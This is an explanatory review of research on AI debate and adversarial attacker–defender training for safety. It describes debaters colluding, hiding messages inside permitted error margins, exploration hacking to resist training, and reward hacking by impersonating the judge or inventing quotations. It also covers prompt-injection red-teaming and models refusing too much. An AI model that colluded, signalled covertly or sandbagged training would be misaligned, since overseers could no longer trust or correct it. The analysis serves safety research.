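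A debate about where to go on holiday follows only one line of argument, whereas a full comparison would cover the beaches, the weather and every other destination. Each debater picks the point that the other is least able to answer, so the outcome of this one line is evidence of how the others would have ended. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch another professional try to punish it and count the points at the end.

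Suppose Alice gives a false answer. If refuting a lie is easier than defending one, Bob can give the true answer, expose the flaw in Alice's and win, so Alice would have done better to tell the truth. When both are honest, neither can gain by switching to a lie, so honesty is an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters are honest in every equilibrium, but they say that only experiments can settle whether lies are harder to defend. One reason for doubt is that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

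Their mathematical result replaces the person with a judge that never makes a mistake but can do only short calculations. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, so Alice also states how many there are below 500,000, which fixes her figure for the upper half too. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds she is claiming only that a single number is or isn't prime, which the judge can check. With perfect debaters, a judge like this can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

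Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture, and two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the debates. Part of this improvement came from the judge choosing between only two digits in the debates. When the judge could choose any of the ten digits, and every wrong choice counted as a win for the dishonest debater, the honest debater won 74.4 per cent of the time. The debaters also couldn't fake a pixel, whereas a language model can make false statements.

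### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob can expose Alice only if he knows the correct count for every range she mentions. In the proof he has unlimited computing power, which real models lack. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this limit with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate even if both know it exists. Such arguments had arisen unplanned in experiments.

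Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from cryptography. A number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but can only guess which. If he guesses wrong, Alice wins with a false claim, although she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

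One solution is to stop the debaters from splitting claims into smaller and smaller ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For example, a model that wrote a program would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

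### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debaters split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that the judge can check. At each step, Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers.

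Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so Bob has defeated the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

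The same answer from Bob would also be a problem for an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and she knows it, she can gain 0.1 by challenging any of them, but Bob has cast doubt on her whole argument while losing very little himself. If she splits the subclaim into ten more, he can assign even less doubt to each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, which means that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. They measure this with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability *e* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ*e* of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10.

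Their example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies of a drug show it works, when two thirds of them do. To overturn this majority, Bob must cast doubt on a quarter of the favourable studies. If he spreads that doubt evenly, he has to give each favourable study a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, however many studies there are. Alice can then gain 0.25 by challenging any sound one, and ρ is 4.

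If Alice gives correct answers, knows the answers to her own subclaims and uses a stable argument, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any Bob, where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. For any Alice, some Bob can limit her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. With three levels, her guaranteed payoff is 1/256 when ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The smaller this payoff is, the more debates developers have to run before training can distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones.

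Brown-Cohen and colleagues first circulated the protocol in 2025, and their July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. The theorem still assumes that the judge is right about the final subclaim and that Alice can find a stable argument, which may be impossible for a mathematical proof in which every step matters. If she can't find one, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. Bob may also need a lot of computing power, because the proven limit on how much he needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, that factor is more than a billion.

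The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good enough strategy for Bob exists, but training would still have to find it.

### Why opposed rewards don't rule out collusion

None of these results rules out collusion, because the debaters' rewards are opposed only over what the judge scores, and two copies of a model may share an interest in something else. For example, both might benefit if a company adopted a research plan that left AI systems with less supervision.

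Suppose Alice proposes such a plan and Bob knows of a flaw in it. Each debater gets 1 for winning the debate and −1 for losing, plus an extra *v* if the judge accepts the plan. Bob gets 1 if he exposes the flaw and −1 + *v* if he stays silent. In a single debate, he therefore has a reason to expose the flaw unless *v* is at least 2, so the opposed rewards protect the judge when the debaters' shared stake in the plan is small.

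But training consists of many debates. Suppose the two keep meeting, take each role equally often, and stay silent about each other's flaws until one of them breaks the arrangement. Wins and losses then cancel out, and each gets *v* per debate on average, compared with 0 if they debate honestly. If each gives the next debate δ times the weight of the current one, silence is worth −1 + *v*/(1 − δ) to Bob, and exposing the flaw is worth 1. Silence is at least as good if δ ≥ 1 − *v*/2. For a stake of *v* = 0.1, δ must be at least 0.95, so nearly opposed rivals must be very patient, as in the pricing example. Copies might not need patience. If each assumes that the other will make the same choice, as several models did in the similarity experiment, it compares *v* with 0 and prefers collusion whenever *v* is positive.

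Irving and colleagues concluded that letting debaters remember earlier debates wouldn't change how they ought to play, because the game is zero-sum. That is correct if the debaters care only about winning. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal calculations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. This would help Bob if he wants to win, but if he and Alice have a shared stake, it would also help each of them check that the other is keeping a bargain.

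The debate game could stop being zero-sum in two ways. If one debater, Alice, is very capable, she might hack the computer system that runs the debates so that she and her opponent, Bob, both win forever. Bob could win by reporting the attempt, but he would have little reason to if he expected to win anyway. Alternatively, the designers might reward both debaters when both seem honest. The debaters could then agree on consistent lies, because the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty.

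A debater can also pursue another aim without telling a lie that would make it lose the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports the probability of each step in a long calculation. Bob can stop the debate and accuse her of a wrong report. The judge then estimates the probability by repeated sampling and rules against Alice only if her report is off by more than a small tolerance.

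Alice incurs no penalty for errors within that tolerance, so she can use them to convey information about something the judge never asked about. For example, she might make all her reports slightly too high if some hidden hypothesis is true and slightly too low if it is false. The information this reveals grows with the square of the bias, so halving the bias cuts the information to a quarter. But the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long debate can reveal a great deal even if each report reveals very little.

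Holland and colleagues focus on what the judge learns, since a debater could influence later decisions by choosing which true statements to make and how to frame them. The debaters also read each other's statements, so they might use this freedom to send each other messages. Bob's reward gives him no reason to object in either case, because he would lose the debate if he accused Alice of an error within the tolerance. Holland and colleagues propose checking whether Alice's reports err in the same direction over many rounds. This check limits the strategy they studied, but it requires more work from the judge, and a debater could still hide information in other ways.

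### Would training prevent collusion?

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, agrees with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained game between two players, such as debate, the chance of collusion probably approaches 100% as the players become superintelligent. He finds Drexler's opposing argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups of AI systems.

Debate has most of the features that Drexler thought would help AI systems collude. There are only two debaters, they are copies of one model, each reads everything the other tells the judge, and they meet repeatedly under rules that both know. But their rewards are opposed, and either debater can defeat collusion alone by exposing a lie.

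One reply to Dalrymple is that training works against debaters who lose on purpose. If Bob sometimes exposes a flaw and sometimes stays silent, he gets more reward when he exposes it. Training should therefore gradually remove his silence, even if he and Alice would gain from it. This pressure applies regardless of what Bob wants or how patient he is.

Training can only reinforce what a model does. A million debates will provide plenty of examples to reinforce if a debater exposes one flaw in a hundred, but almost certainly none if it exposes one in a trillion. The total reward doesn't reveal the problem either, because when one model plays both sides of a zero-sum game, its two payoffs add up to the same number whether it debates honestly or colludes with itself. AI safety researchers call it exploration hacking when a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy that training would reward.

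Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat this as a major gap in their argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing work that would take humans one or two weeks. It then hands over a research paper, and the company resets the data centre.

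The argument has four steps. First, debate training has brought the agent close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy. Second, in such an equilibrium the agent is rarely wrong. Third, continued training keeps it that way while it works. Fourth, the few remaining errors aren't enough to cause a disaster. The case against collusion rests on the first step. If two debaters have settled into losing debates on purpose, at least one could earn more by exposing the other, so they aren't at an equilibrium of the game the judge scores. The theory predicts honesty at equilibrium, so the company couldn't then use it to infer that the agent is honest.

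The evidence for the first step is thin. Developers can see when further training stops improving the debaters' results, but this would also happen if the debaters had settled into stable collusion. Efficient methods can find the equilibrium of a small game of the same type if every strategy can be listed in a table, but a language model has far too many strategies for that. Buhl and colleagues expect training to approach the equilibrium because it rewards good play. They think exploration hacking is the main thing that could prevent this, but describe that view as "mostly a hunch".

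Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for exploration hacking. One is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward falls a lot, she had been playing below her ability or Bob had been holding back. If it hardly changes, that is some evidence of an equilibrium, but the result would be the same if Bob still avoided the winning criticism. Developers could also sample many answers from a weaker model that they trust, to see whether it finds high-reward strategies that the debaters avoid. Buhl and colleagues expect that new methods for examining a model's internal workings will be necessary, and they say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

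Two other parts of their plan could fail through collusion. A model that imitates human judges would decide most debates, and it might deliberately misrepresent their judgement to help the agent. The company would also put the final paper through several debates and use it only if it passed every one. But this helps much less if the same model conducts every debate, as in the earlier calculation for identical critics. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs of the agent might also coordinate without communicating because they are the same system. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

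### What happened when researchers trained debaters

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate stops a model from fooling its judge. Developers increasingly have one language model grade another's work during training. The model being trained may then learn to get high grades without doing better work, which is known as reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues used difficult mathematics problems because they could check the grades against correct answers withheld from training.

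The model being trained was from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. In the baseline, the model acted only as Alice, who wrote a solution, and her reward was the fraction of the judge's eight verdicts that were in her favour. In the debates, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution in at most 150 words and received 1 minus Alice's reward.

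| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Checking against the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers, a small but lasting improvement. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell and the judge became worse at recognising wrong answers. She had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them. With debate, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same and Alice's stayed near its peak. This stability matters for tasks where developers have no correct answers, because they couldn't tell when to stop training before accuracy fell.

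The opposed rewards clearly produced antagonism. Bob's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and learned to object to trivial ambiguities in the problems. Bob behaved the same way when instructed to argue as strongly as possible against Alice.

Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing collusion when they told both players to mislead the judge. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and Bob to defend her when she was wrong and attack her when she was right. At first they often complied, and Bob conceded to solutions that were plainly flawed. As training continued, Alice began to solve the problems correctly, and her best accuracy was about the same as under normal instructions. So training can make models abandon a plan that it penalizes, at least when the plan comes from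 a prompt.

This supports the reply to Dalrymple only weakly. Alice also abandoned her instructions when there was no Bob, because the judge could recognise some correct answers and rewarded her for them. If the judge couldn't have recognised any, Bob would have been the only check on her. Bob kept inventing errors to the end, and once Alice was usually right, his instructions to mislead and his reward both favoured attacking her. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild, because the models had been told to mislead and hadn't learned to want to. A model with a goal of its own might also try to protect that goal from training, which would require exploration hacking.

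The experiment also showed that the critic can fool the judge. Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually end this way unless the designers restrict the players. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply improved the verdicts, even though her replies contained capital letters and accusations.

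### What antagonism costs

Models can behave this way without any debate training. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (October 2025) compared competitive and cooperative debates between existing models. The task was to decide whether another model's answer contained a mistake. The answers came from three kinds of work, including writing a mathematics problem that met a list of requirements and checking a claim against evidence. The six pairs of different models included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old.

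A judge who always sided with whichever model in a pair was right would have made 18 to 77 per cent fewer errors than the better model alone. But competitive debate, in which the two models had to argue for opposite verdicts, usually did much worse than the better model alone. Chen and colleagues scored each method out of 100, giving more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. Competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower for four of the six pairs. The debaters misrepresented what the task required, offered fake evidence and made overconfident claims, and the judge overlooked many real mistakes.

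In the cooperative version, the researchers asked each debater to supply evidence the other had missed, admit when the other was right and look for weaknesses in its own claims. This was the only kind of debate that did better on average than the stronger model alone. A third version, which asked the models to reach agreement, did slightly worse on average than the stronger model. A strong model paired with a weak one often gave up its correct judgement, and the two repeated each other's arguments. This counts as collusion in the broad sense, even without any intent to deceive the judge.

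Chen and colleagues explain the failure of competitive debate with a model of cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect the sender's payoff. If the judge expects both debaters to say whatever helps them win, the judge may learn nothing from either, and debaters whom nobody believes have no reason to be informative. This outcome is also an equilibrium, so rewarding victory doesn't guarantee that debate will help. Its existence conflicts with Irving and colleagues' hope that every equilibrium is honest. Their hope depends on lying being a disadvantage, because the opponent can lead the judge to a statement that the judge can check. The debates in which models faked evidence without losing evidently didn't meet that condition. Chen and colleagues accept that competitive debate has helped judges in other experiments.

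The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of antagonism. The cooperative version also checked the debaters' quotations against the original text and asked for calibrated statements of confidence, which might improve a competitive debate too. The competitive debaters had assigned sides, so one of them always had to defend a wrong verdict, whereas Irving and colleagues let both debaters argue for the truth.

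The researchers' theory of cooperative debate also assumes that both models have the goal of informing the judge. That may be reasonable for models that follow their instructions, and making such models compete seems to greatly disadvantage their users. But if hiding a mistake serves both models' goals, an instruction to cooperate gives neither an incentive to reveal it.

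## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

Debaters compete to persuade a judge, whereas in red-teaming one language model tries to make another misbehave. Developers then use the successful attacks to repair the target. Early attackers worked on a fixed target. More recent projects train the attacker and the defender together, so each has to adapt as the other improves.

### One model attacking a fixed target

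In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's language model Gopher to attack a chatbot built from the same model. The attacker wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model flagged offensive answers. With only a one-line prompt, the attacker produced half a million questions, of which 3.7 per cent drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to provoke such replies, and its success rate rose above 40 per cent. But 78 per cent of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because it had learned to keep asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

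Training against a fixed target rewards this kind of repetition, since an attack that works once will work every time. Perez and colleagues penalised the attacker for straying from its original way of writing, but the more variety they preserved, the less often it succeeded. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) describes a related problem, in which attackers abandon difficult topics for easier ones. Perez and colleagues suggested training the attacker and the target jointly to keep finding and fixing failures.

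### A game with a safety theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request. It tries to disguise harmful requests without changing their purpose, and to make harmless ones look suspicious. As the defender, it sees only the rewritten request and answers it. In both roles, the model can reason privately before responding. A judge model then scores the exchange, and training adjusts the weights that both roles share.

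In the idealised version of the game, a reward model gives each prompt and answer a score between −1 and 1. The defender wants the score to be high and the attacker wants it to be low, so the game is zero-sum, like debate. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. The theorem states that if the two are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

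1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender would answer some prompt, *x*, unsafely.
2. The attacker could send *x* every time and bring the average score down to −1. Since it can't gain by changing its strategy at equilibrium, the average must already be −1.
3. The defender could refuse every request and score at least 0 on average. It would therefore gain by changing its strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

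The last step relies on the assumption that a plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. If the reward model scored refusals as low as harmful answers, the defender would gain nothing by refusing, and unsafe answers could survive at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption consistent with most reward models used in safety training, which rate both harmfulness and helpfulness.

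The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful defender. Suppose that for some requests no answer scores better than a refusal. If the attacker sends only those, a defender that refuses everything can't improve its score, and the attacker can't lower it. The two are then at equilibrium, even though the defender would also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a recipe. This is why the attacker in the experiments also rewrites harmless requests, which the defender is supposed to answer.

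The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a defender answers some prompt perfectly nine times in ten, scoring 1, and harmfully the tenth time, scoring −1. Its average score on that prompt is 0.8. If the attacker can hold the score to 0 with other prompts, it gains nothing by sending this one, so training need not penalize the harmful answer. For a defender whose answers vary, the theorem guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0.

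### How the training reward differs from the theorem

The reward in the experiments has two main parts. The defender gains *h* for a harmless answer and loses *h* for a harmful one. It also gains *f* for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses *f* for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward for this part of the game is the negative of the defender's.

| Defender's response | Harmful request | Harmless request |
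|---|---|---|
| Refuses | *h* + *f* | *h* − *f* |
| Answers harmlessly | *h* − *f* | *h* + *f* |
| Answers harmfully | −*h* − *f* | −*h* + *f* |

The proof still works if *h* is larger than *f*, because refusing then always scores above 0 and answering harmfully always scores below 0. If the two are equal, a harmful answer to a harmless request scores 0, the same as a refusal, so the proof no longer rules that answer out.

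Liu and colleagues add two more rewards. Both players earn one for separating their reasoning from their answer in the required format. The attacker earns the other for keeping a harmful request harmful, or a harmless one harmless, when rewriting it. The game is no longer zero-sum, since both players can earn the formatting reward at once.

The paper's appendix deals with this by treating the extra rewards as rules about which strategies the players may use. The scores within those rules are still zero-sum, so the appendix applies the theorem to this restricted game. The guarantee covers only attackers that follow the rules. The original proof doesn't work for the restricted game, because it compares the defender with one that refuses everything, and the rules forbid refusing harmless requests. The rules also require the attacker to produce some harmless prompts, so it can't send *x* every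 time. The proof can be repaired by considering harmful and harmless requests separately, as long as some permitted defender can refuse all the harmful ones and answer all the harmless ones safely.

Training can't enforce such rules exactly, so it penalises violations. The penalised game matches the restricted one only as the penalties grow without limit, though Liu and colleagues note that large penalties keep the error within a bound. They also say the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

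However, the extra rewards give the players little common interest. An attacker that ignores the required format loses the same number of points whatever the defender does, so the defender can't trade those points for an easy attack. Once both players follow the rules, the game is constant-sum again.

### What self-play achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. One was a modified Llama model that refuses almost no requests. For comparison, they also trained each model only as a defender, on a fixed set of requests. In both cases they mixed in ordinary answers from the original model to preserve its conversational ability. The table shows how often each model responded harmfully to disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of test prompts.

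| Model | Before training | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% |

Self-play did better for every model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of an attacker that adapts. The fixed training set consisted of plain requests, while in self-play an attacker disguised them, so some of the improvement may have come simply from practising on disguised requests. On a second public set of disguised requests, self-play did worse than defender-only training for four of the five models, though by less than one percentage point.

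Under the theorem, a defender at equilibrium would be safe against every attack, but the trained models still answered 21 to 54 per cent of WildJailbreak requests harmfully. During training, the defender's rate of harmless answers had settled near 100 per cent, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it had approached the safe region. Success against its own training partner is therefore weak evidence that a defender has reached equilibrium. Attacks spread over several turns, which the game doesn't include, still succeeded on 66 per cent of the harmful tasks tried on the 14B Qwen model, down from 76 per cent.

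The defender's improvement is unlikely to be only a quirk of the judge model used in training. When Liu and colleagues repeated the training of one model with a judge from a different developer, the model improved about as much. Attack success also fell in tests that used other judges, although different judges could share a blind spot.

On a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the four standard models stayed within half a percentage point of their original scores. Their scores for following precise instructions about format and length fell by roughly 6 to 9 points, but training only the defender lowered them about as much. The ordinary answers in the training mix mattered more for conversation. The 14B Qwen model trained with them won 38 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4o, slightly more than before training. Leaving them out made the model safer on WildJailbreak but reduced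 its wins to 21 per cent.

The clearest benefit of training the attacker and defender together was more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it repeated itself much as the attacker had in 2022. They sorted about 250 of its attacks into 35 known types, and 86 per cent were of a single type. With self-play, the most common type made up 30 per cent. By a standard measure of variety, the self-play attacks were equivalent to 4.6 equally common types, compared with 1.9 for the attacks trained against a fixed defender. The attacker facing a fixed defender also kept the original purpose of a request only about 60 per cent of the time, so its success came partly from changing the task.

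### One model in two roles

The opposition in this experiment comes from the instructions and the scores. After training, the same weights can write an attack when given the attacker's instructions and resist one when given a user's message. A chess player who practises alone can try to win with each side in turn without developing a lasting wish for either to lose. Similarly, nothing in the results suggests that the model acquired two opposed goals, or a goal of harming whichever copy it faces.

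The experiment also gave the two roles little opportunity to collude. They had one exchange at a time, couldn't read each other's reasoning and had almost nothing to gain by cooperating. The experiment shows that opposed rewards can make a model search for another's faults, but not that the search would continue if both models had a reason to hide those faults.

The attacker and defender might settle into easy attacks and easy defences even without any intent to collude. As in debate, their combined reward would not show this, so training has to treat each role separately. Liu and colleagues compare each attack's result with the average for attackers, and each defence's result with the average for defenders. A better-than-average attack therefore becomes more likely, even though it lowers the defender's reward. They found this separation critical for getting one model to learn both roles.

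The Llama model did sometimes make the defender's task easier by refusing to attack at all. In a sample of its attempts from the second half of training, 25 per cent were refusals, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the Qwen models. The reward discouraged refusals, because they don't preserve the harmful request and are easy to defend against. Their effect resembles that of collusion, but the likely cause is that the caution Llama had learned as an assistant carried over into the attacker's role.

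Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's known tendency to refuse too much. But the modified Llama, which began with almost no tendency to refuse harmful requests, also refused 7 per cent of the time as an attacker during training. This suggests that learning to refuse as a defender can itself make a model refuse as an attacker. The standard Llama's defences improved despite the refusals, so an attacker that works three quarters of the time can be useful.

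The defender can also make its task too easy by refusing anything that looks suspicious. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step, the Llama defender answered only 53 per cent of harmless requests written to look harmful. With private reasoning it answered 85 per cent, and adding ordinary answers to the training raised this to 94 per cent. The harmless requests in the game did not by themselves prevent excessive caution.

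### Separate attackers and defenders

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker and defender should not share weights or have exactly opposite rewards. They reason that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right prompt is necessarily unsafe to deploy as the defender. Sharing weights can also make the attacker refuse, as happened with Llama. Whether learning to attack changes how a model behaves outside the game is a separate question.

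Paulus and colleagues object to exactly opposite rewards because the attacker can win by making the defender produce nonsense. Nonsense is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, so it earns the defender a low score and the attacker a high one, but a defender trained against such attacks learns little about safety. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Both players now score badly when the defender produces nonsense, so they are only partly opposed, which makes the attacker more useful.

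The reward table for Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' method, has a version of the same problem. A judge might classify nonsense as a harmless answer that isn't a refusal. If the request was harmful, the defender would then get *h* − *f* instead of the *h* + *f* it gets for refusing, so the attacker would gain by making the defender produce nonsense. If the request was harmless, the defender would get full marks for nonsense.

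*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) instead keeps one model in both roles, with zero-sum rewards. It argues that this prevents degenerate solutions in which both roles' scores improve together. Zero-sum scores can't improve together, but a weak attacker facing a weak defender can also produce stable scores, so this doesn't show that either role is performing well.

The available comparison favours separate models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders and compared them with the two earlier methods, using the same 7B Qwen model as the defender in each case. Attacks succeeded much less often against its defenders than against those from Self-RedTeam. On two tests, its defenders matched those trained by Paulus and colleagues, but they did worse on two others. A defender also became more robust when it trained against a 14B attacker instead of a 7B one. When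 one model plays both roles, developers can't switch to a larger attacker without also replacing the defender.

*MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. It found that an ordinary model makes a poor attacker at first, so it begins by training the attacker to imitate examples from a collection of attacks. The two models then take turns learning, each while the other is held fixed, on an equal mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

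OpenAI has used a similar method on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. It specialises in prompt injection, planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent obeys them instead of its user. The attacker can test a draft attack on the defender, study the response and revise the attack before submitting a final version.

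Wallace and colleagues train this attacker against a varied population of defenders that are also learning, so that it can't specialise in exploiting one defender's quirks. The attacker earns reward for a successful attack, but nothing if it breaks the rules about what a realistic attacker could change. The defender earns reward for resisting and for finishing its original task. The rewards are usually asymmetric, so the two are only partly opposed. For example, both do poorly if an attack stops the defender from finishing its task but doesn't achieve the attacker's aim.

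The finished attacker found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. In scenarios from a public competition, it succeeded more often than human red-teamers. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which the researchers call their most resistant model to prompt injection so far, though they say robustness is far from solved. The developers chose the attacker's aims, such as extracting simulated private data. Its success is therefore easy to check, but it has no incentive to look for kinds of misconduct that nobody has specified.

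### Training two models to cooperate

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains two models with a shared goal. One answers the user, and the other checks the answer and suggests corrections. Both start as copies of Llama 3.1 8B but have separate weights, and both remain in use after training.

The answering model earns 1 if its answer is safe and doesn't wrongly refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. The checker's main reward is the change in that score after its feedback. The checker earns 1 if the first answer is unsafe and the revised one is good. It loses 1 if its advice spoils a good answer. An improvement counts only if the checker judged the first answer correctly. Without that condition, the checker still learned to give useful advice but became worse at recognising which answers needed it.

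Their interests differ slightly, because the checker can earn an improvement reward only when the first answer is bad. The answering model has no reason to help the checker by giving bad first answers, since training also rewards good ones. As the answering model improves, the checker has fewer mistakes to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the checker alone first and then the two together. The table shows the average rates of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests and of wrong refusals on two sets of harmless ones.

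| System | Harmful answers | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Answering model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two models without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Only the checker trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Both trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Both the verdict and the content of the feedback mattered. When the researchers replaced the checker with a fixed sentence based on the correct verdict, the system still gave harmful answers 7.0 per cent of the time and wrongly refused 16.6 per cent. A model apparently needs an explanation before it will answer a harmless request that looks dangerous. Training also made the checker intervene less often, on only 6.7 per cent of ordinary requests.

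The two projects' results don't show that cooperation works better than competition. Both projects tested Llama 3.1 8B on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. Self-play reduced harmful answers from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent, and the cooperative method reduced them from 39.0 to 4.6 per cent. Both starting figures are for the same original model, so the tests can't have been equivalent. Zhang and colleagues also trained on disguised requests from the same collection, whereas Liu and colleagues started with plain ones. And the cooperative system has a second model to correct its answers, while the self-play defender works alone.

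Comparisons within each study are more informative than comparisons between studies. For Llama, adding an attacker reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 25.9 to 21.4 per cent, and adding a trained checker reduced them from 13.2 to 4.6 per cent. The checker made the larger difference, but it requires running another model whenever somebody uses the system.

The checker corrects answers to whatever requests it receives, but it isn't rewarded for inventing requests that would expose new faults. An attacker is, so developers could use an attacker to search for faults and a checker to correct them. Both depend on a judge that can recognise a bad answer. If the judge misses a fault, the attacker isn't rewarded for exposing it, nor the checker for correcting it.

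## Trying to reverse a trained model's goal

Self-play gives two roles opposite scores, but the proof that AI systems with exactly opposite goals can't both gain from a takeover is about what the systems want, not how they are scored. Developers who hope to rely on the proof therefore need two models with opposite goals. In the 2022 exchange, Cannell and Yudkowsky were each right about a different operation. Cannell said that a utility function is easy to invert, while Yudkowsky thought this was far beyond anyone's mastery of neural networks.

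A developer can negate a reward simply by putting a minus sign in front of the score. Training a model on the negated reward takes as much work as training it on the original, and the resulting model may be unusable. Producing a model with the opposite goal to the original model's is harder still, because a model's goal can differ from the reward it was trained on.

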